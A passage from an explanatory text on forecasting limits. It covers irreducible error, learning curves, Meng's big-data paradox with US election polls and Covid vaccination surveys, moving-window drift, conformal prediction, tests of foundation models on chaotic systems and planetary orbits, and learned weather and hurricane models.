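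An error floor estimated from a curve does not measure chance alone. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) found that, for image models trained on one task and used on another, the estimated floor also depended on the data available and on how much the tasks differed. Error does not always follow a power law. In one study of decision trees that Viering and Loog discuss, an exponential curve fitted best for 64 data sets and a power law for 13.

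Extra cases sometimes make a forecast worse. Yan, Mohr and Viering trained more than 20 standard methods on growing samples from 72 classification data sets (*LCDB 1.1*, 2025). The error rose significantly at some point in 11% of the curves, and in 7% it had not recovered by the largest sample. Only 1.5% of the curves for decision trees were irregular, against 58% for one type of support vector machine. Linear discriminant analysis did worst when there were about as many cases as variables. The team used default settings, so careful tuning might remove some of these failures, and its statistical test allowed up to 5% false alarms.

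More data can also change which model is best. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees on 36 data sets, in which the two models' learning curves crossed on 15. Logistic regression, the simpler model, did better with few cases, while the more flexible trees did better with many. A forecaster who collects more cases but keeps the simple model may miss part of the benefit.

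### Why a new variable can lower the floor

Irreducible error depends on which predictors are used. Suppose that half the patients in a clinic will develop a disease. A blood marker averages +1 in those patients and −1 in the others, and is normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule based on this marker predicts disease when it is above 0 and misclassifies 15.9% of patients. Data from a million more patients would help estimate the cut-off more precisely, but could not bring the error rate below 15.9%.

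A second marker of the same quality lowers the floor to 7.9% if the two vary independently within each group, and four such markers lower it to 2.3%. Each marker separates the groups in a new direction, so by Pythagoras's theorem the distance between them grows with the square root of the number of markers. In general, the floor is

E∞ = Φ(−s)

where *s* is half the distance between the group averages, in standard deviations, and Φ(−s) is the chance that a normal variable falls more than *s* standard deviations below its average. With *k* equally good markers, *s* is √k.

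*Cliff-Learning* (2023) analyses a classifier of this kind. Moving the groups further apart reduces the lowest error the classifier can reach. Adding variables that do not distinguish the groups leaves that minimum unchanged, but the classifier then needs more cases to reach any given accuracy. Knowledge of the system helps a forecaster find variables that do distinguish the groups. In the Los Angeles ozone project, for example, anyone who knew the chemistry would have wanted to measure car exhaust if it had varied more.

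Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) review ways to estimate the highest accuracy any forecast of a system can reach in *Predictability of Complex Systems*. They argue that such an estimate shows whether improving the algorithm is worth the effort. But an estimate based on only one kind of record may reveal little about what a new kind of measurement could achieve. A clinic whose algorithm already misclassifies only 16% of patients should stop improving it and look for another marker.

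### When the sample differs from the population

The learning curve describes what happens when extra cases come from the population the forecaster wants to predict. Many large data sets instead contain whoever happened to respond, buy or click. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) worked out how much this selection matters when a sample average is used to estimate a population average, as election forecasters do with polls.

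Take a population of N people, and let G be 1 for each person who supports a certain candidate and 0 for everyone else. Let R be 1 for each of the *n* people who answer the poll and 0 for the others. The response rate is f = n/N. The average of G among respondents equals the average of R × G over the whole population divided by *f*. Subtracting the population average of G gives

error = [average of RG − f × (average of G)] / f

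Since *f* is the average of R, the expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G. A covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), and we can write σ for that of G. The result is Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

It is exact for any sample, however people came to be in it, as long as they answer truthfully.

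Suppose that 2.3 million of 230 million eligible voters respond, that the electorate is evenly divided, and that the correlation between responding and supporting the candidate is 0.005 in size. Then *f* is 0.01, σ is 0.5, and the error is 0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of *m* people has a typical error of 0.5/√m, which is also 2.5 points when *m* is 400. More generally, the equivalent random sample has about

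f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

members, which comes to 404 here. The usual formula for random samples would give the poll of 2.3 million a margin of error of less than 0.07 points.

In this example, a correlation as small as 0.005 makes a tied race look like 47.5% to 52.5%, because about 0.95% of the candidate's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. If ten times as many people responded, at rates of 9.5% and 10.5%, the result would be the same but with a smaller margin of error. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Random sampling avoids the problem because it keeps the typical correlation near 1/√N, which is about 0.00007 for a population N of 230 million.

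Meng took the 0.005 from a survey of the 2016 US election, in which Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to respond. The 2.3 million is a rough guess at the total number of responses to all the polls of that campaign. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the analysis for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 adults and found a correlation of −0.0030 among people who had voted. When all respondents were included, the 4,222 people surveyed in Texas were as informative as a random sample of 19, hardly more than the 88 in Wyoming, who were as informative as a random sample of 17.

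Nobody can calculate the correlation ρ from the sample, because everybody in it responded. Chooi therefore used the 2016 value to correct the 2024 figures, which reduced the typical error in the estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias had hardly changed in eight years, and Chooi warns that it may change in future.

### The test on vaccination surveys

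Meng's identity is algebra, so it holds for any survey, but it doesn't show whether correlations large enough to matter occur outside elections. The Covid-19 vaccination campaign in the United States offered a rare chance to check, because the government counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with the official count.

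A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 every two weeks. In May 2021, the Facebook survey estimated that 70% of adults had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, when the official figure was 53% (Harvard, 2021). The Household Pulse estimate was 14 points too high. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with only about 1,000 responses per round, was 4.2 points too high at that time, and its 95% intervals included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been as accurate as the Facebook survey.

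People without a college degree, who were less likely to have had a vaccine, were badly underrepresented in the Facebook survey, and its operators did not correct for education or race. The Census Bureau corrected for both, but its estimate of vaccine uptake was still more than ten points too high. To separate the effect of recruitment from that of the corrections, Bradley and colleagues weighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos data by age and gender, the main variables used to weight the Facebook survey. The resulting estimate was 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access.

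In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who operated the Facebook survey, objected to an earlier version of this analysis. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but explained that they had designed it to detect changes and compare places, for which a constant bias does little harm. The earlier version had put the equivalent random sample at 20 people, too few to include someone from each of the 50 states. Reinhart and Tibshirani calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer, to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did.

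This defence works well for the rankings but less well for the trends. The survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. The value of a biased data set therefore depends on the question, and an equivalent sample size calculated for one question may be wrong by a factor of a thousand for another.

Results from other countries are similar, although they do not show that small surveys are accurate. In India, the Facebook survey had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a designed survey about a tenth its size, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate.

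### Data that go out of date

Even a perfectly representative record becomes less representative as the world changes. Suppose a shop estimates the current level of demand for a product by averaging its sales over the last *w* periods. The level moves up or down at random in each period, by a step with variance *q*, and sales in each period differ from the level by random noise with variance σ².

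Averaging reduces the squared error from noise to σ²/w, but older sales figures miss the steps that came after them. Almost every figure in the window misses the latest step, so nearly all of that step enters the error. Half the figures miss a step in the middle of the window, so half of it enters. These fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average of their squares is about 1/3. The *w* steps together therefore add about qw/3:

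squared error ≈ σ²/w + qw/3

The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

best w = σ√(3/q)

If σ = 10 and q = 1, the best window is 17.3 periods:

| Periods averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.00 | 1.67 | 21.67 |
| 17 | 5.88 | 5.67 | 11.55 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 33.33 | 34.33 |

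Averaging 100 periods is worse than averaging five, although it uses twenty times as much data. More data from the same periods would still help. If the shop combined its figures with those of three others with the same underlying demand, σ would fall to 5, the best window to about nine periods, and the squared error to 5.8.

A shop can do slightly better by giving old figures less weight instead of cutting them off. Exponential smoothing, an older method that Petropoulos and colleagues still consider valuable, reduces the weight by a constant percentage for each period of age. In this example the best reduction is about 10% per period, which lowers the squared error to 9.5. Predicting the next period's sales adds a further 101 to the squared error because of the coming step and the new noise, and no choice of window can reduce this addition.

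The shop needs to estimate *q* to choose the window, and it cannot predict a structural break from a record of slow drift. If a competitor opened next door, the shop would forecast better by immediately discarding most of its history, much as Hoadley's firm rebuilt its credit models every couple of years.

### Chance and ignorance

A forecast of 50% can express uncertainty from chance, which statisticians call aleatoric, or uncertainty from ignorance, which they call epistemic. For example, a person would give heads a 50% chance on a fair coin, and also on a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails if they didn't know which. One toss of the trick coin shows which it has, but the chance of heads on the fair coin is still 50% after a thousand tosses.

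Irreducible error is due to chance, given the available predictors, although a new variable may make some of it predictable. Error from limited data or a wrong model is due to ignorance. More cases reduce the error from limited data. The usual formulas leave out error from a wrong model because they assume the model is right, which is why the Facebook survey's margin of error was tiny.

How to act on an uncertain forecast depends on whether more data would reduce the error. A shop that is unsure of next month's sales because customers are fickle can only hold spare stock. If it is unsure because the product is new, it can order a small batch first and learn from the sales.

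### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, attaches an interval to a forecast without assuming that the model is right. In its simplest version, the forecaster trains any model on part of the data and sets aside, say, 99 other cases. The forecaster then uses the model to predict those cases and sorts the 99 errors by size. The 90% interval for each new forecast extends above and below it by the 90th smallest error.

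If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and if it is, the interval contains the outcome. This holds whether the forecast comes from a neural network, a structural model or a guess, but a poor model makes large errors and so has wide intervals.

A 90% prediction interval's coverage is an average over all cases. If one day in ten is stormy, a weather forecaster's intervals could contain the outcome on 95% of calm days and only 45% of stormy ones, and still average 90%. The interval also doesn't show how much of its width comes from chance and how much from ignorance.

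The counting argument requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. A trend, a distribution shift or a biased sample breaks this condition. Suppose the shop knows the level of demand exactly today, keeps forecasting that level, and sets 90% intervals from errors caused by noise alone. After 100 periods of drift, the variance of its errors will have risen from 100 to 200, and the intervals will contain only about three quarters of the outcomes.

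Statisticians have since weakened the assumption in several ways. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and three colleagues published a version of the method that allows for changes in the mix of cases. If a hospital's patients become older, for example, it gives more weight to past errors on older patients. This works only if the forecaster knows or can estimate how the mix has changed, and if the relation between the predictors and the outcome stays the same.

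In 2023 the same four statisticians published a version for gradual change, which gives recent errors more weight than old ones. Coverage may fall below 90%, but by no more than a weighted measure of how much the old cases differ from the new one. The forecaster usually cannot calculate that measure from the data and has to assume a rate of change, as the shop does when it chooses a window.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that needs no such assumption. It widens the intervals after each miss and narrows them after each success. With a target of 90% coverage, a miss raises the next interval's nominal coverage nine times as much as a success lowers it, so the two balance when one forecast in ten misses. Over time the share of misses approaches 10%, however the data behave. With a typical step size, the proof guarantees only that the share is within about nine percentage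 points of 10% after 1,000 forecasts, and within one point after 10,000. The guarantee does not cover any particular forecast, and after a structural break the intervals may miss several times in a row before they are wide enough.

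## Experiments on systems whose laws are known

When a forecast fails on real data, researchers may be unable to tell whether the record was too short, the method was poor or the world had changed. In a simulation, they set the law, the noise and the amount of data, and can change one at a time.

Simulations also help test foundation models, which developers train once on broad data for use on many new tasks. This training has used much of the publicly available time-series data, so a real series may not be a fair test because the model may have already seen it. Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-Shot Forecasting of Chaotic Systems*, knew of no foundation model trained on the classic chaotic equations, which made those equations a good source of unfamiliar series.

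### General-purpose methods on 135 chaotic systems

*Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (Gilpin, 2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 simulated systems from fields such as climatology, neuroscience and astrophysics. For each system, every method received about 1,000 noise-free measurements of all the system's variables, covering ten of its main cycles, and then forecast without further information.

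Some systems are more chaotic than others, so Gilpin measured the forecasts in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Lorenz's doubling time of 2.4 days for large-scale weather corresponds to a Lyapunov time of about three and a half days.

The best methods stayed accurate for 14 Lyapunov times on average, and for about 22 on one system. Five was typical before large learning models became common. The leading methods were general-purpose neural networks, including a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) and N-BEATS, a network designed for time series of any kind. None of them assumed that the series came from a system of equations.

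A small error grows by a factor of about 1.2 million (e¹⁴) over 14 Lyapunov times, so forecasts this long would normally be out of reach with even slightly noisy data. Gilpin also used a lenient criterion, counting a forecast as accurate as long as its average error since the start stayed below 50% on a scale that runs to 200%. Small early errors could therefore offset larger ones later.

With shorter records, some of the methods Gilpin called physics-based had an advantage. They built in general assumptions that suit systems governed by equations, but not the equations themselves. One of them, a neural ordinary differential equation, learns how fast each variable changes in a given state. Another, called nVAR, predicts the next values from a weighted sum of past values and products of past values. The errors of both fell steeply at first as data was added, then levelled off above those of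 the large networks. N-BEATS did well with both short and long records. nVAR and a related method also came close to the best networks with about a hundredth of the training time.

The assumption behind nVAR suited this collection because most of the 135 systems have equations dominated by products of two variables, like the *xy* terms in Volterra's model of fish. nVAR could therefore learn an almost exact rule for calculating the next step. It might do worse on systems with other kinds of equations.

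Gilpin's results support Sutton's view that general methods overtake specialised ones as data and computing power grow. They do not show that data can replace a structural model, because the comparison did not include one. A forecaster with the true equations and a noise-free starting point could have predicted accurately well beyond 14 Lyapunov times.

The ranking of methods also depends on the set-up. Gilpin tuned only one setting of each method, the number of past values it used at a time. *Machine Learning for Predicting Chaotic Systems* (2024) reports results for more thoroughly tuned methods on the same collection. In one set of tests, a simple linear method had a median error of 0.23%, compared with 18% for a recurrent neural network and 34% for the method of analogues. In a second set, nearly every method did much worse, and these three had errors between 54% and 57%.

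### Forecasting unfamiliar systems

Gilpin trained a new model for every system. Zhang and Gilpin then tested whether a foundation model could forecast these systems without being trained on each one. They used Chronos, which its developers had trained on about 100 billion observations, none from chaotic systems of this kind. They gave Chronos 512 successive values of one variable, covering about 17 Lyapunov times, and used it to predict the values that followed.

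Chronos's forecasts stayed accurate for up to about one Lyapunov time. This is far less than 14 Lyapunov times, but the test was harder, with fewer values, only one variable at a time and a stricter limit on the error. The three largest versions of Chronos beat all but one, N-BEATS, of the five models that Zhang and Gilpin had trained on the same 512 values.

Chronos did best when the last 30 values resembled an earlier stretch of the series, which suggests it was largely copying what had followed that stretch. Such copying is close to the method of analogues, and it works here because these systems have few dimensions and soon return to nearly the same state. The forecasts got worse when the researchers made the systems' behaviour drift over time, because earlier stretches became a poorer guide to what came next.

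*Context parroting* (2025), a follow-up by the same two researchers, found that deliberate copying outperformed leading foundation models on such systems. It concluded that a model that cannot beat copying has arguably not learned the physics, and that copying can score well on both short-term and long-term accuracy.

Training on related systems improved the forecasts. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, started from 129 known chaotic systems, altered their constants at random, coupled them in pairs and kept the combinations that were still chaotic. They trained a model, also called Panda, on about 20,000 of the resulting systems. They tested it on another 9,300, all descended from 20 of the original systems that they had kept out of the training data. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ChaosNexus*, trained a model with a different design on the same systems and compared it with several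 others:

| Method | Training data | Error over 128 steps (%) | Error over 512 steps (%) | Error in attractor dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | None | 92.1 | 114.4 | 0.106 |
| Chronos, largest version | General series | 82.7 | 103.0 | 0.219 |
| Chronos with further training | General series, then chaotic systems | 69.8 | 100.8 | 0.210 |
| Panda | Chaotic systems | 69.6 | 102.3 | 0.227 |
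| ChaosNexus | Chaotic systems | 68.9 | 100.3 | 0.203 |

Further training on chaotic systems brought Chronos almost level with the two models designed for them, so the choice of training data mattered more than the design. All the errors are large, on a scale that again runs to 200%. Copying was the least accurate method at both distances, behind even the original Chronos. But it reproduced the dimension of the attractor best, because a copied stretch of real motion has the right shape even if it comes at the wrong time.

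Lai and colleagues also tested which kind of additional data helps. They kept the total amount constant but varied the mix from 128 simulations of each of 156 systems to one simulation of each of about 20,000. The error on unfamiliar systems fell as the number of different systems rose. The ChaosNexus team also found that longer records of the same systems hardly helped. A learning curve for this task therefore has to show how error changes with the number of systems as well as the number of measurements.

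Some of what these models learned carried over to real data. Panda forecast the motion of a double pendulum, the posture of crawling worms and the voltages in electronic circuits more accurately than a version of Chronos further trained on chaotic systems. ChaosNexus, which had no training on weather, forecast temperatures at weather stations over five days with a mean error below 1°C, while rival models trained on up to 473,000 samples from those stations had errors of at least 3°C. But the rivals were general time-series models, not weather models. An error this small is also surprising for a forecast based on three weeks of local readings, because a front due in four days may not have affected the station yet.

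### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model that forecasts an unfamiliar system well may have learned something general about how such systems behave, or it may only be good at continuing curves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used the orbits of planets to distinguish the two. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets very precisely by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to many other problems:

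F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa's team simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems kept out of training, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. To examine what the transformer had learned, the team then used an inductive bias probe, which tests how a trained model generalises from a small amount of new data.

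A simpler experiment by the same team shows how the probe works. A counter moves along a row of five squares, starting on the first, and a network learns to predict its moves. The moves "right" and "right, right, left" both leave the counter on the second square. The researchers assign 0 or 1 to each square, give the network a few sequences of moves labelled with the final square's 0 or 1, and have it label other sequences. They repeat this with many assignments. A network that keeps track of the counter should give the same label to any two sequences that end on the same square, and should often give different labels to sequences that end on different squares. A transformer whose predicted moves were all legal scored 0.48 on the first measure and 0.68 on the second, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

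For the planets, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers used 100 different simple functions of these quantities to label small sets of orbits, and retrained the transformer on each set. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

In a more direct test, the researchers retrained the transformer to predict the force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as examples. Its predictions were poor. They then repeated the test with 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits, to find the law implied by the predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same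 search found Newton's law every time when the team applied it to a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

That comparison was somewhat unfair, because the transformer received only positions and may have had no way to work out the planet's mass from them. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, because gravity pulls a heavier planet more strongly, but the planet is harder to accelerate by the same factor. However, the positions determine the distance, and three of the five formulas leave it out.

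Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello, Richens and Everitt's example of a network forming an internal picture of the board. When the team trained networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, the reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks had recovered enough of the board for their original training task, but not always all of it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found a similar gap in simple simulated control tasks, where some systems earned high rewards even though their internal predictions soon diverged from the simulation.

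### Three assumptions that changed the result

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had failed to learn Newton's law and found that it could learn the law when given three general assumptions.

The first is that nearby points in space are similar. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. At the start of training, the transformer had no information that neighbouring intervals were more alike than intervals at opposite ends of the solar system. Liu's team found that the trained transformer had only partly learned which intervals lie next to each other. Without a good map of space, it could not calculate distances reliably. Using fewer intervals improved the map, and giving the transformer coordinates as ordinary numbers removed the need to learn one.

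But ordinary numbers caused another problem. When the transformer made further predictions from its own earlier ones, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The second assumption is therefore that the past positions may be slightly wrong. Liu's team added random noise to them during training, so the transformer learned to correct small errors. With the right amount of noise, this version predicted orbits better than the best version with intervals, regardless of the amount of training data.

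These two changes produced accurate orbits but still not Newton's law. The third assumption is that the next position depends only on the immediate past. Over a short time step, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

where the acceleration depends only on the current position relative to the sun. Two positions are therefore enough to calculate the next one. Liu's team limited the transformer to the last two positions and checked whether a weighted sum of its internal values matched the gravitational force. The match was almost perfect, accounting for 99.9% of the variation. With the last 100 positions, the figure was about 90%. Instead, the internal values of that version matched the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, as if it were fitting a curve to the whole orbit in the way Kepler did.

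The version that fitted ellipses also predicted better over long periods, because using many positions made it less sensitive to noise. A researcher who chose by accuracy on withheld orbits would therefore have rejected the version that had learned to calculate forces. Liu's team knew to try two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. An earlier project had also recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but its neural network had Newton's laws of motion built in.

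If a planet continues undisturbed, a model can forecast its path from the ellipse alone, without having learned the force. If a collision knocked the planet into a new orbit, the model with 100 positions would have a mixture of positions from the old and new orbits, while the model with two would soon have only positions from the new one. Liu's team expects a model based on forces to work much better in situations unlike its training data, but did not test this.

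Even the successful version had learned less than Newton's law. Every sun in these simulations had the same mass, so the transformer did not need to infer how strongly each one pulled. Two positions give a planet's location and speed but not the mass of its sun, so a transformer limited to two positions would have lacked necessary information in data like Vafa's, where the masses varied. The researchers also had to know which quantity to look for inside the network, because it output a position, not an equation.

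### Simple patterns that large models missed

Forecasting models can also fail on series far simpler than an orbit. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (*Foundations without Fundamentals*, 2026) tested three leading foundation models, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, on series from 28 artificial processes, including straight lines, waves and random noise. Each model received 208 values and had to forecast the next 48. They chose processes for which they knew the best possible forecast.

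Chronos-2 continued straight lines almost perfectly but underestimated exponential growth. The true series rose 1.9 times as fast as its forecast, and its error was 37% of the error from repeating the last value. An analyst could have made a nearly perfect forecast by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the values. All three models tended to predict values too close to the past average. That tendency is often sensible for sales or temperatures but not for an epidemic in its early stages.

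The researchers also gave each model a second series that ran exactly 48 steps ahead of the first, so it already contained all the values to forecast. The models hardly used this perfect leading indicator. For random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step, it reduced Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error from repeating the last value. Copying the indicator would have reduced the error to zero. Chronos-2 could use a second series when it extended into the future and matched the first series at every step, so the difficulty was in detecting and using the delay.

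Ghoroghchian's team then trained Chronos-2 further. Training on exponential series more than halved its percentage error on them, and training on leading indicators reduced its errors on those by 17% to 24%. Training on all 28 processes at once improved it only slightly. The team suspects that the model's design limits it, but acknowledges that longer or different training might help.

The same weakness appeared in measurements from two stations on the Delaware River, about 100 miles apart. Changes in the flow take roughly 14 hours to travel between them, so the upstream station provides early warning. The researchers compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with 840 adjustable numbers that takes a few minutes to train. Without the upstream readings, Chronos-2 was clearly better. Adding them reduced DLinear's error by 24% and Chronos-2's by only 6%, which left the two almost level.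 A large general model can therefore be the better choice when the only data available are a series' own past values, but lose that advantage when someone who knows the river's direction of flow supplies the right measurement to a much simpler model.

### From clean simulations to real systems

Most of these experiments used conditions that favour learning from data. The attractors of Gilpin's 135 systems have an average dimension of about 2.2. At that dimension, about 160 independent states are enough to find an analogue at 5% precision, according to the formula of Platzer and colleagues with the same constant as before. No record could be long enough for the whole atmosphere. Success on the small systems shows that chaos alone does not prevent long forecasts from data, but it is weak evidence about systems with many dimensions.

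Lai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but regard small systems as building blocks of larger ones. In support, they report that Panda, trained only on small systems, outperformed its rivals on a simulated flame front and on fluid flow past a cylinder. Both are much more complicated than the training systems but only weakly turbulent.

Measurement noise would shorten Gilpin's longest forecasts considerably. If a measurement of the present is wrong by 1% of a variable's range and the user can tolerate an error of 30%, the horizon formula gives ln(30), or about 3.4 Lyapunov times. Even a forecaster with perfect equations would face this limit, unless they could reduce the error by combining several measurements. A starting error of one millionth of the range gives about 12.6 Lyapunov times.

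The researchers also chose in advance which variables to record, and in most of the tests the law did not change between the training period and the forecast. Real forecasters seldom have either advantage.

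## Weather models learned from data

By most common measures, neural networks trained on past weather now match or beat the best models built on the equations of air flow. They also run thousands of times faster. Weather had looked like one of the least promising subjects for learning from records, because the atmosphere has far more dimensions than the simulated systems in those experiments and nobody can measure all of it.

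### From one state of the atmosphere to the next

A learned weather model is a neural network that receives the state of the atmosphere and outputs the state a fixed time later, usually 6 to 24 hours:

state at t + Δt = network(state at t)

The forecaster feeds the network's output back in as its next input until the forecast reaches far enough ahead. A 15-day forecast in six-hour steps requires running the network 60 times.

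*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's hurricane model, WeatherNext Cyclones. The model represents the state of the weather as six quantities, including temperature, humidity and wind, at 13 levels of the atmosphere, and five more at the surface. On a global grid with points a quarter of a degree apart (28 km at the equator), each state contains about 86 million numbers. The model receives the two latest states, along with a map of land and sea, the height of the ground, and the time of day and year.

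Developers train such a network by running it on past states, comparing each output with the state that followed, and adjusting the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. Alet's team used 39 years of six-hourly states, about 57,000 in all. Pangu-Weather, an earlier model from the Chinese company Huawei, has about 256 million adjustable numbers, according to *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023).

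Learned weather models are trained on a reanalysis, a gridded history of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, because no instrument network has ever measured the whole atmosphere on a regular grid. Most developers use ERA5, which ECMWF produced by running its weather model through the past and correcting it with observations from each 12-hour period. Where there are few instruments, as over the southern oceans, the model's equations carry in information from surrounding areas. Bonavita credits reanalyses with making learned weather models possible.

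Small errors build up as the network works from its own output. Many developers therefore train it on several steps in a row, but this tends to blur the forecasts. Huawei's team instead trained four networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combined them so that each forecast needs as few steps as possible. A 31-hour forecast takes one step of 24 hours, one of 6 and one of 1, instead of 31 hourly steps.

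### Accuracy against physics-based models

*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison organised under the World Meteorological Organization, collected ten-day forecasts from 11 weather services for 122 starting dates in 2024, a year chosen to avoid the periods on which the learned models had trained. For temperature about 5.5 kilometres up, ECMWF's physics-based model had smaller errors than the other services' physics-based models. Learned models that copied a 2023 Google design were about as accurate as ECMWF's physics-based model, and ECMWF's own learned model, AIFS, was more accurate. ECMWF has issued AIFS forecasts alongside its physics-based ones since 2025.

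A weather service can therefore catch up with the leading physics-based model by training a network, although the services that did so in this comparison trained on ECMWF's data.

The usual score, based on squared errors, gives learned models an advantage that may be partly superficial. Suppose that a gust 10 metres per second above normal is equally likely to hit either of two towns. A forecaster who names one town is right half the time. The other half, the forecast is off by 10 in both towns and the squared errors total 200, so the average total is 100. A forecaster who predicts 5 in both towns always totals 25 + 25 = 50, which is a better score, but never predicts a realistic gust. A network trained to reduce squared errors similarly learns to smooth out features whose location it cannot predict.

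McTaggart-Cowan's team found this smoothing in every learned model. By day ten, all of them had too little wind energy in features smaller than about 2,000 km. China's model had the lowest temperature errors after the first week but also the most smoothing, and its forecasts resembled an average of many possible outcomes. Smoothing can matter a great deal when forecasting storms, which are stronger when their central pressure is lower. Bonavita compared forecasts of Typhoon Doksuri made five and a half days ahead in 2023. Pangu-Weather predicted a central pressure of 986 millibars and ECMWF's physics-based model predicted 957, but the actual pressure was 944.

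### The record at the US National Hurricane Center

Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on global weather and records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Experts had estimated each storm's position, strongest wind and size, and the model learned to predict these directly. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were about as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

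The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its daily work in 2025 and published the results in its yearly review (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, wrote it). The center compares each forecast with a simple baseline that predicts a storm's path from its present motion and the behaviour of past storms, without any information about the surrounding weather:

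skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The official Atlantic forecasts reached a skill of 72% at two days, meaning their errors were 28% as large as the baseline's. The baseline is a data-only forecast based on the tracks of past storms. Its large errors show how poorly those tracks predict a new storm's path without information about the atmosphere around it.

DeepMind's forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks were slightly better than the official ones from 12 hours to three days ahead. The model did especially well in the eastern Pacific from two to five days ahead. At five days in the Atlantic, the official forecasts had an average error of 162 nautical miles. DeepMind's average error was 165 and that of GFS, the US government's physics-based global model, was 360, according to preliminary figures from the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy that TechSpot reported.

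The official forecasters could consult DeepMind's output, so some of their accuracy may be due to the model. Several people who check the model's results, including Cangialosi, also co-wrote Alet's paper, but measuring errors in a storm's position requires little interpretation.

The model's lead over the official forecasts grew in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that, up to September 6, the model's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were only as accurate as the official ones, and a method that combines several models and corrects their recent biases did best. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle,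 while conventional models at first predicted Louisiana.

Official forecasters change their forecasts gradually, accepting some loss of accuracy, because an evacuation is hard to plan around a track that jumps every six hours. A comparison of average errors doesn't measure this consistency. DeepMind's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026 were the most accurate overall, but they jumped erratically.

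In 2025, ECMWF's learned model forecast storm tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple average of past storms. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports an error of around 70 knots for a set of difficult cases, which a simple correction of the model's output reduced to about 23 knots. The model's forecasts therefore contained useful information about storm strength, even though their winds were far too weak. DeepMind had avoided much of this problem by training its model on experts' estimates of peak winds.

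Meteorologists had long thought that good forecasts of storm strength required a very fine grid. DeepMind's model uses points 28 km apart, and its developers say they do not fully understand why this is enough.

### Why 40 years of data are enough

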